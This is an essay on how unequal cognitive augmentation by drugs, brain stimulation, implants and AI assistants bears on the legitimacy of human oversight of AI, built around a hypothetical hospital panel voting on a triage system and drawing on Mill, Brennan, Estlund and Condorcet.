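# Cognitive enhancement inequality and the legitimacy of human oversight over AI

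## Augmentation, oversight and legitimacy

In human oversight of artificial intelligence, overseers have the task and the authority to watch an AI system, judge what it does and, where needed, correct or stop it. Some overseers use an AI assistant to help them judge another AI system, some take drugs to stay alert, and others have no such aids or turn them down. This inequality raises a question of legitimacy, the moral right to make decisions that bind other people. When overseers with aids disagree with overseers without them, whose judgment should count?

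A hypothetical hospital panel of five must decide whether the emergency department may deploy an AI system that ranks arriving patients by urgency. The developer has given the panel the system's rankings and the actual outcomes for 40,000 past patients. A physician and an engineer on the panel use an AI assistant to search the records, run comparisons and draft summaries. A nurse declines the same assistant, partly because he wants to form his own view and partly because it runs on a model from the company that built the ranking system. Two patient representatives have no assistant because the hospital bought licences only for its staff. The physician and the engineer find that the system puts more patients in the right order than the present staff do, and they vote to deploy it. The nurse reads 200 records himself, notices that older patients with vague complaints are often ranked near the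 bottom, and votes no. The patient representatives side with him. If all votes count equally, the panel rejects the system by three to two.

The physician and the engineer are assisted overseers, and the other three are unassisted overseers, one by choice and two for lack of access.

### What counts as augmentation

Augmentation, in the broad sense, is any deliberate improvement of a person's thinking beyond its usual level, whether by drug, brain stimulation, implant or AI assistant. Philosophers more often use the term "enhancement", and they differ on what it covers.

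The philosopher Allen Buchanan defined a biomedical enhancement as "a deliberate intervention, applying biomedical science", that acts directly on the body or brain and aims to improve a capacity most people have, or to create a new one. Because the definition depends on the intervention's aim rather than its result, an intervention can meet it and still do no good. Buchanan's example, according to the review of *Beyond Humanity* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, is a better memory that overloads the person who has it. He also accepted that people can enhance cognition by means outside biomedicine, such as literacy.

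Bostrom and Sandberg (2009), in *Cognitive Enhancement*, define cognitive enhancement more broadly, as "the amplification or extension of core capacities of the mind" by improving information processing inside or outside the head, so software can qualify along with pills. But they require the improvement to reach core capacities such as attention, memory or reasoning, so an assistant that could only sort triage records might not qualify. They also point out that an enhanced person need not be especially capable. Someone with a poor natural memory may improve it and still remember less than a person with early Alzheimer's disease whose memory was good to begin with. We therefore can't infer which of the two, the augmented physician or the unaugmented nurse, judges better from augmentation alone.

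In *On the Need for Epistemic Enhancement*, Danaher (2013) uses a narrower concept. He defines epistemic enhancement as any biomedical intervention intended to improve or add to the capacities people use to acquire knowledge, including moral knowledge. He starts from a proposal to sharpen eyewitnesses' recall with magnetic brain stimulation and suggests that judges and jurors might be candidates too, which brings the idea close to oversight. Under his definition, a physician who took the stimulant modafinil before the panel met could count as enhanced, but her colleague with an AI assistant could not. The broad sense of augmentation needs to cover both because the AI assistant is the aid that divides this panel, and because it carries different risks from modafinil, since it may be closely connected to the system under review.

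### Enhanced, or acting as if enhanced

An AI assistant may improve a physician's assessment without improving her mind. Similarly, a pocket calculator gives the right answer without making its user better at arithmetic, because it does the reasoning for them. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, suspect that most near-term AI aids to decision-making would work the same way. They therefore propose "intellectual augmentation" as a broader term that includes true enhancement, which changes how the person functions.

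In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in four games out of five. An employee of its developer, DeepMind, placed the stones where the program recommended. In *Artificial Intelligence and Human Enhancement*, Nyholm (2023) asks whether that employee had become a better player than the champion. If he barely knew the rules but heard each move through a hidden earbud, he would seem a genius to an onlooker. Nyholm suggests that such a person acts as if he were enhanced, and that AI has made him, in a limited respect, "artificially intelligent".

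Anyone who thinks the enhancement is real can appeal to the extended mind thesis of the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. On this view, an outside object can become part of a person's mind if it is constantly present in her life, its information is easy to reach, and she endorses that information more or less automatically. The standard example is a notebook. If an AI assistant can meet the same conditions, its reasoning is partly the physician's own, and her mind has grown. Clark has since argued, in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), that building such hybrid thinking systems is basic human nature.

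There are two objections, and for oversight they are not equally serious. One concerns autonomy. Nyholm reports that Chalmers, and also the philosopher Karina Vold, doubt that the thesis extends to AI systems that do most of the work by themselves. A model that writes an entire assessment from a one-line request is a poor match for a notebook. The other objection concerns automatic endorsement, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) identifies as the dominant way in which teams of humans and AI fail. If so, a person who uses a language model well consults it and does not absorb it. This seems to me​an awkward result for

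 anyone who defends assisted oversight by way of the extended mind: an overseer whose assistant had become part of her mind in Clark and Chalmers's sense would have stopped checking it.

*Human Enhancement and Augmented Reality* (Gordon, 2024) offers a more useful test. It imagines a heart surgeon whose glasses display the patient's vital signs and history during an operation, so that the surgeon easily infers a risk of complications. An amateur wearing the same glasses could not draw that inference, so the success still belongs mainly to the surgeon. The same test can be applied to the physician on the panel. If a passer-by using the assistant would have produced the same assessment, her role is close to that of the man who moved AlphaGo's stones. She is closer to Gordon's surgeon if her training made the difference. Which comparison fits depends largely on whether the assistant lays out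 the records or drafts the conclusion.

How much the dispute matters depends on what people want from an overseer. Nyholm contrasts two tests of enhancement: whether it produces good results, and whether the person deserves credit for them. The first test is enough if the overseer only needs to catch a dangerous ranking. But a hospital may also want someone who can answer for the decision, and then the second test matters more. Erler and Müller make a similar point about a person who leaves serious moral choices to an AI adviser and can only repeat the adviser's reasons.

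### What overseers do and what oversight is for

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law call for it. An overseer needs enough understanding to recognise a problem and enough control to act on it. Gaube and colleagues warn that an organisation creates an illusion of human control when it gives people responsibility without control. Their definition allows overseers to use technology, so the physician's assistant does not disqualify her as an overseer.

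*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) classifies oversight work by where the human stands relative to the "loop" of the system's operation. A human in the loop approves each decision, as when a triage nurse confirms every ranking before it takes effect. A human on the loop monitors the system and steps in on exceptions, as a shift leader might do from a screen. A human over the loop sets the system's objectives and reviews its overall performance. The panel works over the loop, and it can also shape the other roles by approving the system on condition that a nurse confirms each ranking.

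The most obvious purpose of human oversight is to catch errors. Another is to keep responsibility with people, so that they stay "in control of, and accountable for" the system, as *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* (2025) puts it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes two conditions for this. The system's behaviour must respond to human reasons, and it must be traceable to a person who understood it and could influence it. The book's example of failure is a ration shop that relied on Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system. The system did not respond to the country's constitutional commitment to food, and no identifiable person bore effective responsibility when the shop turned someone away.

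Oversight also expresses the values of the people a system affects. Gaube and colleagues count judgments about justice and fairness among an overseer's tasks, and *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025) stresses the ability to recognise when a situation calls for ethical judgment. The panel needs that ability. How often the system misranks older patients is a factual question, which the assistant may answer better than the nurse can from 200 records. But a larger sample can't settle whether a gain for most patients justifies a longer wait for some of the frailest, because that is a question of value, and the patient representatives have an obvious claim to a say in it.

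### Deciding well and having the right to decide

Deciding well means reaching decisions that are correct, or at least likely to turn out well. Legitimacy is the moral right to make the decision. Acceptance means that other people believe the decision-makers have that right, or go along as if they believed it. Social scientists often use "legitimacy" for acceptance, which makes the two easy to confuse.

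The panel can make good decisions, have the right to decide, or be accepted by staff and patients, and any of these can occur without the others. Suppose the physician and the engineer are right that the system would save lives. If they switch it on over a weekend without telling their colleagues, they have made a good decision that they had no right to make. Suppose instead that the panel follows fair rules and rejects the system by three to two, and patients die in a queue that the system would have reordered. That decision was bad, but the panel may still have had the right to make it. Staff and patients might also trust the panel completely because they do not know that the developer chose its members. Or they might ignore a properly appointed panel because they think nobody without an AI assistant can understand the question.

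The view that better judgment confers a right to more power leads toward epistocracy, in which political power is distributed according to knowledge or competence. Evidence that assisted overseers judge better would bear directly on whether they decide well, but it would take a further moral argument to show that they have a greater right to decide.

### AI help for overseers

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output, or on its silence. The physician shows it if she accepts a summary that reports no serious age gap and never opens the records behind it. The engineer shows it if he skips the older patients because the assistant has flagged none of them. His error is harder to notice because there is no statement for him to doubt. Deference is broader than automation bias. A person defers when she adopts the AI's answer in place of her own, whether or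 not that answer is right. Some deference is sensible, because an overseer who trusts nothing ends up doing everything herself. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes this trade-off as a main concern in research on automation. Long reliance can also cause deskilling, the loss of a skill because a machine now does the work that kept it in practice.

Amplified oversight, also known as scalable oversight, is the use of AI to help humans supervise AI that may exceed them. The nurse read half of one percent of the records, and no panel could read them all with the same care. Amplified oversight relies on the fact that checking a suspected error is often easier than finding it. The assistant searches all 40,000 records and returns, say, thirty doubtful rankings with reasons, which the physician then judges for herself. The hope is for complementarity, where a human and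 an AI together do better than either does alone. But if the assistant has the same blind spots as the system under review, it may not return the rankings that reveal the pattern the nurse found, and the physician can check all thirty cases carefully and still miss it. Her judgment would then lack independence, the degree to which an overseer's errors are unrelated to those of the system overseen.

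People disagree about how such a panel should decide, and they hold four main positions. Some would give augmented overseers more weight because they think these overseers judge better, which could turn the panel's three-to-two rejection into an approval. Others would give all overseers equal standing, so that nobody loses a say for lacking or refusing an assistant. A third group wants overseers whose judgment does not depend on the system under review or on closely related systems, even if those overseers work more slowly and notice less. A fourth group would divide the work among institutions, so that assisted specialists might estimate how often the system fails while a representative body decides which failures are tolerable.

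## Who has augmentation and who does without it

The dispute over the hospital panel matters in practice only if augmentation separates some overseers from others. How far it does so depends on the kind of augmentation, and the kinds philosophers discuss most make the least difference today.

### Stimulants and modafinil

People who take a drug to think better mostly choose modafinil, a narcolepsy drug, or the stimulants methylphenidate (Ritalin) and dextroamphetamine, which doctors prescribe for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) pooled 47 placebo-controlled studies of healthy adults who were not short of sleep. It measured each drug's effect as a standardised mean difference, the gap between the average scores on drug and placebo divided by the spread of the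 scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

Modafinil came out at 0.12 and methylphenidate at 0.21. If scores follow a bell curve, an average person would move from the 50th percentile to about the 55th on modafinil and to about the 58th on methylphenidate. Methylphenidate did better on some tasks, with effects of 0.43 on recall and 0.42 on sustained attention, so it might do more for a shift leader who watches a screen all night than for a panel member weighing a report. (That is a guess from laboratory tasks. Nobody in these studies was overseeing anything.)

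Roberts and colleagues' estimate for dextroamphetamine is too imprecise to rule out an improvement, although they conclude that the drug produces none. The average effect was 0.21, the same as methylphenidate's, but the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from slightly harmful to moderately helpful. However, the results for all three drugs may overstate their benefits, because 22 further papers lacked usable data and many of those reported no effect. The volunteers were mostly in their twenties and took a single dose.

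An earlier meta-analysis that Roberts and colleagues describe found that modafinil improved memory and executive function more in people deprived of sleep. *Stimulant medications affect arousal and reward, not attention networks* similarly found that stimulants were associated with better school grades only in children who had ADHD or slept too little. A physician who takes modafinil after a night on call may therefore benefit, though much of the benefit is a return to her usual level rather than a rise above it.

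Tests of recall and attention also differ greatly from hard problems. In *Not so smart?*, Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) gave 40 adults each of the three drugs and a placebo, in separate sessions, and asked them to fill a knapsack of limited capacity with the most valuable set of items. The number of combinations grows so fast as items are added that a person has to search systematically. On the drugs, participants spent more time and made more moves, but they were no more likely to find the best solution, and their final knapsacks were worth slightly less. Each move added less value because their search had become more random. People who gained more than average per move on placebo tended to gain less than average on a drug, and vice versa.

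That reversal is an extreme version of a pattern in this research, in which people who start lower tend to gain more. *The effect of fampridine on working memory*, a trial of another drug, cites earlier work in healthy adults in which dextroamphetamine helped only people with relatively low working memory and impaired those with high working memory. The pattern is only a tendency. In *Methamphetamine-induced adaptation of learning rate dynamics depend on baseline performance*, methamphetamine improved scores only for people who performed poorly at first, but the difference in its effect between them and the other participants fell short of statistical significance. *Striatal dopamine dissociates methylphenidate effects on value-based versus surprise-based reversal learning* notes that the earlier brain-imaging studies behind the idea used small samples.

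If the pattern holds, drugs would narrow differences in ability. Dunlop and Savulescu argue in *Distributive justice and cognitive enhancement in lower, normal intelligence* (2015) that fairness gives a reason to offer enhancers to people with low but normal intelligence, because the gains grow as intelligence falls further below the mean. But differences can also narrow because better performers get worse, which does not help a panel. In the knapsack experiment, differences in the value people gained per move shrank by more than half on methylphenidate, partly for this reason.

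Few adults seem to take these drugs without a prescription. According to *The Issue of “Smart Drugs” on the Example of Modafinil*, about 6.6% of American adults used prescription stimulants around 2015, and 2.1% misused them at least once. Those figures are old, and misuse includes taking the drugs to get high. Roberts and colleagues report that survey estimates of lifetime use in the United States and Europe range from 5% to 55%, depending on which drugs the survey counts.

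### Brain stimulation

The most studied technique is transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS), which passes a weak current through electrodes on the scalp. Researchers now often pair it with mental exercises, hoping the current will make the training work better. *Transcranial direct current stimulation combined with cognitive training for working memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) pooled 23 randomised trials in which healthy adults all did the training but only some received real current. The current improved working memory by 0.19 on a scale similar to the one used for the drugs.

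Most of the support for that benefit comes from tasks people had practised, where the effect was 0.42. On working-memory tasks they had not practised, the effect was 0.13, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The difference between the two effects was also uncertain, so the trials don't establish that the benefit is limited to practised tasks. Unpractised tasks matter most for an overseer, though, because nobody can rehearse the exact failure that an AI system will produce. Wang and colleagues also rated only one of 40 sets of results as having a low risk of bias.

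A single session of current without training has a worse record. An earlier experiment with 18 participants reported a large gain in visual working memory, with an effect size above 1, but *TDCS over PPC or DLPFC does not improve visual working memory capacity* reports a preregistered study of 48 healthy adults that found no improvement. *Sex Does Matter!*, a review of how the technique's effects differ between men and women, cites a quantitative review that found no reliable cognitive benefit from single sessions. *No effects of the theta-frequency transcranial electrical stimulation* reports that alternating current had no reliable effect on three standard working-memory tasks, although it mentions a recent meta-analysis that was moderately optimistic. The replicated benefit of stimulation is therefore at most a small boost to training.

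### Implants

A brain-computer interface reads brain activity and turns it into commands for a device. In November 2026 Hong Bo, chief scientist of the Lingang Laboratory in Shanghai, said that about 120 people in China had an implanted interface that had been in place for more than a month, according to *今年是中国脑机接口的临床应用元年* (2026) by the news outlet 澎湃新闻 (The Paper). Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* reports that Neuralink counts more than 30 participants. Its competitor Synchron had implanted devices in ten paralysed patients by November 2025, according to *中国脑机接口植入患者人数已达120人* (2026) by the trade site 科技区角. These counts add up to roughly 160 people, but they come from different dates and cover only these groups.

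The devices replace lost movement or communication. China approved the first invasive system for clinical use in March 2026 (Chu, *2026 marks critical turning point for BCI technology*). It drives an air-powered glove that helps people with spinal injuries in the neck grasp objects, and doctors had written twelve commercial prescriptions for it by November. Neuralink's system lets people with paralysis control a computer, but the implant is still investigational. In late November the US Food and Drug Administration allowed the company to begin a pivotal trial, the late-stage kind that can support an application for approval. The trial will involve people with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement (Dent, 2026, *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*).

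None of these programmes is trying to improve healthy people's reasoning, and none has shown that an implant can. Evidence on safety is also limited. Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, finds small and sometimes overlapping groups of patients and incomplete long-term follow-up, and declines to call any design generally safe. Seth (2024), in *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement*, raises inequality as one of the ethical problems of enhancement implants, but as a future possibility. The inequality that exists now is between patients. For instance, a Shanghai insurance scheme reimburses at most 30% of the cost of the approved Chinese device, so two people with the same injury may have very different chances of getting one.

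### AI assistants

Most of the present inequality among overseers is in access to AI assistants. Using one requires no surgery or prescription, and it can search 40,000 patient records, a task no pill helps a person do.

The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* cites data from the Economic Index of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, showing that AI use is concentrated in mid-to-high-wage knowledge work such as software development and technical writing. Use is lower at both the bottom and the top of the pay scale. The jobs where use is highest usually require a good deal of education, and a hospital or a ministry would recruit its technical reviewers from them. The people about whom an AI system makes decisions may not work in such jobs. On the hospital panel, the engineer probably arrives with months of practice in questioning an assistant, while a patient representative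 may never have used one at work.

Counting users also hides differences between them. One person may have a free chatbot with a daily limit, while another has a paid system connected to their hospital's records. Their country matters too, because an assistant is of little use where its developer doesn't sell it, the internet connection is poor or the model handles the local language badly.

Assistants can narrow or widen the gap between weaker and stronger users, probably depending on what the user still has to contribute. If an assistant writes a complete assessment of the ranking system, the weakest reviewer on the panel can hand in something close to the engineer's report, and the gap in output shrinks. The gap widens if the assistant instead returns thirty doubtful rankings with reasons. A physician who knows how a heart attack presents in an 85-year-old can use them, as the surgeon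 could use the display in Gordon's glasses, but a reviewer without that knowledge can't. Oversight mostly resembles the second case. Even when two reports look equally good, only one of the reviewers may be able to tell when the assistant has made a mistake. Whether assistance improves the judgments themselves is a separate question.

### What developers have and outsiders lack

The gap that affects oversight most directly is between AI developers and everyone else. The leading developers have stronger models than the ones they release, and their staff can use these to check a new system. Regulators, outside evaluators and the public have only the released models and whatever further access the developer grants. Anyone who uses a public assistant to evaluate an unreleased model is therefore likely to have a weaker tool than its developers do.

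Buying more licences would not close this gap, because part of it is a lack of information. The hospital panel can use its own records, without the developer's help, to measure how often the system places older patients too low. But it can't learn from them whether the developer had already found the problem with a stronger internal model, tried to fix it and given up. The panel does not know which other records to ask for. An outside evaluator with extensive access to a model's answers could be in the same position if the developer withheld its training data and internal test results.

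Expertise is also unevenly spread. According to World Economic Forum commentary, the European Union's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models, must draw much of its expertise from the organisations it regulates because of a difference in competence, not any conspiracy. Recruiting from developers brings in people who know what to ask but not the models they used in their previous jobs, so a regulator that hires very well can still be behind the developers.

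### Going without

A single count of non-users would combine situations that call for different responses. The patient representatives lack access, which the hospital could fix quickly by buying two licences and perhaps providing some training. A free licence would not help the nurse, because he turned the assistant down. He might accept an assistant from a company with no tie to the ranking system, although he also wanted to form his own view first.

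Suppose the hospital starts to record assistant use in its staff appraisals, and the nurse is passed over for promotion because his reviews take longer. His reasons for refusing haven't changed, but refusing now harms his career. Some colleagues who share his doubts will see what happened to him and accept the assistant. They then appear in the figures as willing users, and the hospital may conclude that nobody objects any more. The same could happen with modafinil on a ward where the staff who stay sharpest through a double shift get the best posts. Whether people who refuse deserve an equal say is a moral question, but an institution can't consider it properly if its penalties have led people to hide their objections.

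At present, a hospital that wanted to correct for unequal augmentation on its panel could ignore implants, since no panel member has one that improves reasoning, and could nearly ignore brain stimulation and pills. A class of overseers with permanently superior minds is still hypothetical, but the unequal supply of AI assistants is already real, and so is the developer's advantage over everyone on the panel, including the two members who have an assistant.

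## The case for giving more weight to augmented overseers

The physician and the engineer lost the vote by three to two, although they had examined far more of the evidence than anyone else on the panel. Someone who thinks this result is a mistake could argue as follows:

1. Some oversight judgments are better than others. The ranking system either puts frail patients too low or it doesn't, and a panel can be right or wrong about that.
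2. Some people reliably make better judgments than others, and augmentation can help them do so.
3. When the stakes are high and the people affected can't opt out, they have a right to a competent decision.
4. Therefore more competent overseers should have more authority, including those whom augmentation has made more competent.

Few people would deny the first premise. The second is empirical and may be true of one aid and false of another. Modafinil's average effects, for example, are small and a poor basis for claiming a bigger vote. The philosopher David Estlund would reject the final step, because he accepts that some people know better but denies that this gives them authority over others. The conclusion also bases authority on competence, so augmentation matters only as a cause or sign of competence.

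### Mill's extra votes

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), the philosopher John Stuart Mill wanted nearly every adult to have a vote. Most voters would then be manual labourers, and he feared that they would bring too low a standard of political intelligence and pass laws in the interest of their own class. He therefore proposed plural voting, in which everyone has at least one vote and better-educated people have more. He thought it was an insult to shut a person out of a common concern, but not to give someone more capable a stronger voice in it.

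Mill was willing to give extra votes based on occupation, as a rough sign of ability, but he also wanted voluntary examinations through which even the poorest citizen could earn them. He refused to award them for wealth, which he called a "supremely odious" basis for electoral privilege. Miller (2015), in *The Place of Plural Voting in Mill's Conception of Representative Government*, argues that Mill meant the scheme to last, rather than to serve only until education spread.

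If the hospital gave the physician and the engineer two votes each, they would outvote the other three members by four to three. Mill would have objected that the hospital bought licences only for its staff, so giving extra votes to licence holders would reward access to money rather than ability. He also insisted that people with extra votes must never be able to outvote everyone else combined. That limit would make plural voting pointless on this panel. The physician and the engineer already win if any one of the other three joins them, so extra votes could help them only when all three are opposed, and Mill's limit forbids them to win in that case.

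### Weighting votes by competence

Mulligan's *Plural Voting for the Twenty-first Century* updates the proposal by dropping the limit and calculating the weights. It starts from a theorem that defenders of equal votes often cite. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. Eleven jurors who are each right 60% of the time reach the correct verdict 75% of the time, and 101 such jurors do so 98% of the time.

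Condorcet's classical theorem assumes that all voters are equally competent. When competence varies, equal votes are usually not the best rule. The most accurate rule weights each vote in proportion to log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the voter's chance of being right. A person who is right half the time gets a weight of zero because her vote carries no information.

Mulligan's example is a patient who must choose between two treatments, only one of which will save him. He consults four interns, each with a 60% chance of choosing correctly, and a specialist with a 75% chance. If he follows the majority, he survives 73.4% of the time. Following the specialist alone raises his chance to 75%. The best rule is to follow the specialist unless all four interns disagree with her, which raises it to 76.3%.

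The same formula applies to the hospital panel. Suppose, for illustration, that the nurse and the patient representatives each have a 60% chance of being right about whether the system would outperform the present staff, and that the physician and the engineer each have a 70% chance. The two assisted votes then outweigh the other three, and the panel approves the system. The assisted votes would still prevail if those members were right only 65% of the time, so a fairly small advantage in competence is enough to reverse the decision.

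But the benefit is also small. With these figures, weighting raises the panel's chance of being right from 75.0% to 76.2%. That gain should matter to an emergency department, but weighting also leaves three of the five members with no influence whenever the other two agree.

The calculation also assumes that the members' errors are independent, which is doubtful for two people who used the same assistant. If the assistant always led both to the same answer, they would in effect be one voter, who would have to be right more than 77% of the time to outweigh the other three.

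Someone must also estimate each member's competence. Mulligan recommends a procedure called Q, which uses only past votes, with no record of which answers were correct. It assigns everyone a provisional competence, uses those figures to estimate which past decisions were right, updates each person's competence accordingly, and repeats until the numbers stop changing. In his simulation of seven voters and eleven elections, weighting votes by Q's estimates gave the correct answer all eleven times, compared with six for a simple majority.

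That is impressive, but Q treats agreement with other voters as a sign of competence. If several overseers share an assistant, they may agree because they share its mistakes, and Q could reward them for it. A hospital has a better option because it can compare overseers' past judgments with patient outcomes. Mulligan says he has "no idea" whether his system would improve real politics.

### A right to competent decisions

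Mill and Mulligan defend unequal votes mainly by the results they produce. Brennan (2011), in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, argues instead from the rights of the people who have to live with a decision. He imagines a jury that ignores the evidence and convicts, another that relies on bizarre conspiracy theories, and a third that convicts a man because he is Muslim. He thinks it would be unjust to enforce any of these verdicts, even if the verdict happened to be correct or the same jurors had judged other cases carefully.

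Brennan generalises from these cases to a competence principle. He argues that it is unjust to take away people's life, liberty or property, or significantly alter their prospects, by force or the threat of force, if the decision is incompetent or morally unreasonable, or if the body that made it is. He applies this to police officers, judges and officials, and then to voters, who choose the people in charge. He concludes that citizens should have to show some competence before voting, perhaps by passing an exam.

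The principle fits the hospital less well than it fits a regulator that can order a company to shut down an AI system, because the hospital threatens nobody with force. Still, a patient who arrives by ambulance can't choose a different triage system, and a bad ranking could kill her. If the reason for the principle is that nobody should carelessly impose serious risks on people who can't refuse them, the principle seems to cover her too.

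The principle supports only a minimum standard. Brennan says he is arguing that incompetent people shouldn't be in charge, not that experts should be. The nurse read 200 records and found a pattern that mattered, so he would probably meet any sensible standard. Once he does, Brennan's argument gives no reason to count his vote for less than the engineer's. The physician could even fail the standard if she approved the assistant's summary without reading it.

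Another of Brennan's examples suggests a possible defence of the physician. Sally knows nothing about the candidates in an election except that her clever and reasonable sister supports one of them. Brennan allows that this might be enough to make Sally a competent voter. By the same reasoning, a physician who relied on an assistant without following its analysis might be competent if she had good evidence that it was reliable on this kind of question. But she would need that evidence before relying on the assistant, and a well-written summary doesn't provide it.

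### Enhancing more people

Most philosophers who have written about enhancement and political decisions want to make enhancement more widely available, which is different from giving enhanced people more votes. Danaher argues that epistemic enhancement could make legal and political decisions more legitimate. He distinguishes instrumental reasons for thinking a procedure legitimate, which are that it tends to produce good outcomes, from reasons based on respect for people as agents, such as whether people are given reasons they can understand when they are overruled.

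Danaher thinks enhancement could make decisions more accurate and help the people affected understand them. Jurors who remember more of the evidence and are less swayed by emotional appeals should reach more accurate verdicts. A defendant who can follow the proceedings is better able to understand why the court decided against him. Danaher also discusses a government that bans private schools based on long expert reports. The parents who lose their choice of school are owed an explanation, and if they can't understand the reports, publishing them does little to explain the ban.

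Danaher's more ambitious claim is that enhancement may be necessary to prevent rule by experts. Courts depend on scientific evidence that judges and jurors often can't evaluate. People who don't understand the evidence can't easily tell whether an expert witness is biased, so they tend to defer. Experts then control part of the verdict, though no one decided to give them that power. Some legal systems require the judge to check whether scientific evidence is reliable before admitting it, and Danaher suggests that enhancement could help judges learn to do this. But he warns that enhancing judges alone could make the problem worse, because jurors, lawyers and litigants would be even further behind.

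The same warning applies to the hospital. If only the physician and the engineer have an AI assistant, the patient representatives may find the technical discussion harder to follow than they did when nobody had one. Danaher expects biomedical enhancement to make voters more independent of one another by making them more confident in their own judgment. AI assistants could instead make the five members less independent if they all put their questions to the same model.

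*Enhancement and Civic Virtue*, by Jefferson, Douglas and colleagues, makes a related case for enhancing the whole citizenry. It defines a civic virtue as an ability, attitude or disposition that a person needs to be a good citizen, such as political knowledge, tolerance, or a willingness to change one's mind in response to evidence. It cites research in which better-informed citizens are more tolerant and more active in politics, and studies suggesting that education causes some of this. Drugs that helped people learn might therefore produce better citizens too, though this is a long inference given how little the present drugs do. The paper acknowledges that people have taken methylphenidate for decades with no visible rise in civic virtue, and replies that nobody has combined it with intensive civic education.

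They also ask why a society shouldn't simply enhance its leaders. Part of their answer is that voters have to notice when a leader becomes corrupt, and this is harder when the leader is much cleverer than they are. Similarly, patient representatives are on the panel partly to monitor the specialists, and they will do this badly if they can't understand the specialists' tools.

Mulligan's mathematics supports the same conclusion. He cites a result showing that the most efficient way to improve a group's decisions is to invest in its least competent members. So the hospital should equip the patient representatives before it considers changing the weight of anyone's vote.

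### Knowledge without better values

Even a very competent overseer may want the wrong things. With the assistant's help, the physician might calculate exactly how much longer frail patients would wait and still care too little about them. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, Persson and Savulescu (2011) argue that cognitive enhancement creates acute problems because it is easier to harm people than to benefit them. They also want research into biological ways to improve moral motivation. In oversight, the skill that lets someone find a weakness in an AI system would also help them conceal or exploit it.

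Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, is more hopeful about cognitive enhancement. He argues that the only reliable ways to improve people morally are upbringing, education and enhancements that improve thinking in general. If he is right, an overseer who reasons better should also tend to reason better about what patients are owed. But his claim is about thinking in general, and an assistant that searches patient records helps with only one task. It might reveal a harm the physician would have missed, but she still has to care about it.

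It would also be hard to establish that a group's values had improved. *Smarter Than Thou, Holier Than Thou*, a review of research on cognitive and moral enhancement, reports that people disagree about which traits to enhance, from obedience and loyalty to compassion. Sparrow, in *Egalitarianism and Moral Bioenhancement*, warns that moral bioenhancement could revive dangerous ideas about natural inequality in people's moral faculties. A hospital that gave extra votes for superior values would face both problems.

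Supporters of the competence position have a stronger case if they limit it to disagreements about how to reach a shared goal. Mulligan's formula applies only to such disagreements, like the one among the patient's five doctors, because when people want different things there is no agreed answer to be right about. So the physician and the engineer might deserve more weight on how many dangerously ill patients the system would miss, but not on how many extra hours an 85-year-old should wait so that others can be seen sooner. The panel's single vote on deployment combines these two questions, so giving their votes more weight would increase their influence over both.

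### Knowledge and partisanship

Another objection is that well-informed people may use their knowledge to defend what they already believe. Gibbons calls this the problem of epistocratic irrationality in *Is Epistocracy Irrational?*. Much of the evidence comes from the political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge, who gave people a 17-item test of political knowledge and divided them at the median score. The higher scorers were more likely to look for arguments on their own side, spent more effort attacking arguments on the other, and shifted further towards extreme views. If this is typical, a system that gives knowledgeable people more power would also give biased people more power.

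An AI assistant could make this worse. If the engineer wants the hospital to adopt the ranking system, he can ask the assistant for the ten best reasons to do so and for replies to everything the nurse has said. He would arrive at the meeting well informed but no more open to persuasion. Jefferson and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk with cognitive enhancement, since people can use greater intelligence to serve their prejudices.

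Gibbons doubts that the findings are as damaging as critics of epistocracy believe. The tests measure fairly basic knowledge, such as what share of Congress can override a presidential veto, and one Italian study used only three questions. They reveal little about people with real expertise. He concedes that this leaves open whether experts are less biased. He also points out that knowledge may not cause the bias. People with strong political commitments have a reason both to follow politics and to defend their side, and less informed people may seem fairer mainly because they care less. In Taber and Lodge's data, participants in the bottom and middle thirds for knowledge held views as extreme as those of the most knowledgeable participants.

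If commitment is the problem, an institution can look for people who have the knowledge without the bias. Gibbons thinks testing a whole electorate for this would cost too much, but that a small body could afford it. A hospital panel is among the smallest such bodies. The hospital could give each candidate an AI system with a known flaw, let them form a view of it, and then show them evidence against that view. This would show which candidates change their minds for good reasons, which knowledge tests don't measure.

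Selecting only open-minded people has a drawback. Gibbons discusses work on how groups of stubborn individuals can reason well together. For example, scientists who refuse to abandon a theory can keep it alive long enough for others to discover that it was right. A nurse who keeps worrying about older patients, even after a reassuring summary, may help the panel in the same way.

### An unrepresentative group with an interest in AI

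Assisted overseers are likely to have more in common than their assistants. At the hospital, both are staff members and neither represents patients. Estlund's demographic objection, which he aimed at Mill and which Brennan adapts to voter exams, is that people who pass a test of competence may share hidden biases that cancel out the benefit of their knowledge. Estlund thinks the objection holds if a reasonable person could have this worry and nobody could show it to be groundless, even without proof that these people would decide worse.

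Brennan replies that the same worry applies to laws that keep children from voting. Adults may share biases that children lack, such as a willingness to leave large public debts to the next generation, but few people find a voting age seriously unjust. He accepts for the sake of argument that a voter exam would be somewhat unjust, but thinks it would be about as unjust as a voting age and less unjust than letting incompetent voters rule. However, everyone excluded by a voting age eventually outgrows it, while patient representatives don't become hospital staff as time passes. The patients most at risk from the system may also be too ill to sit on any panel.

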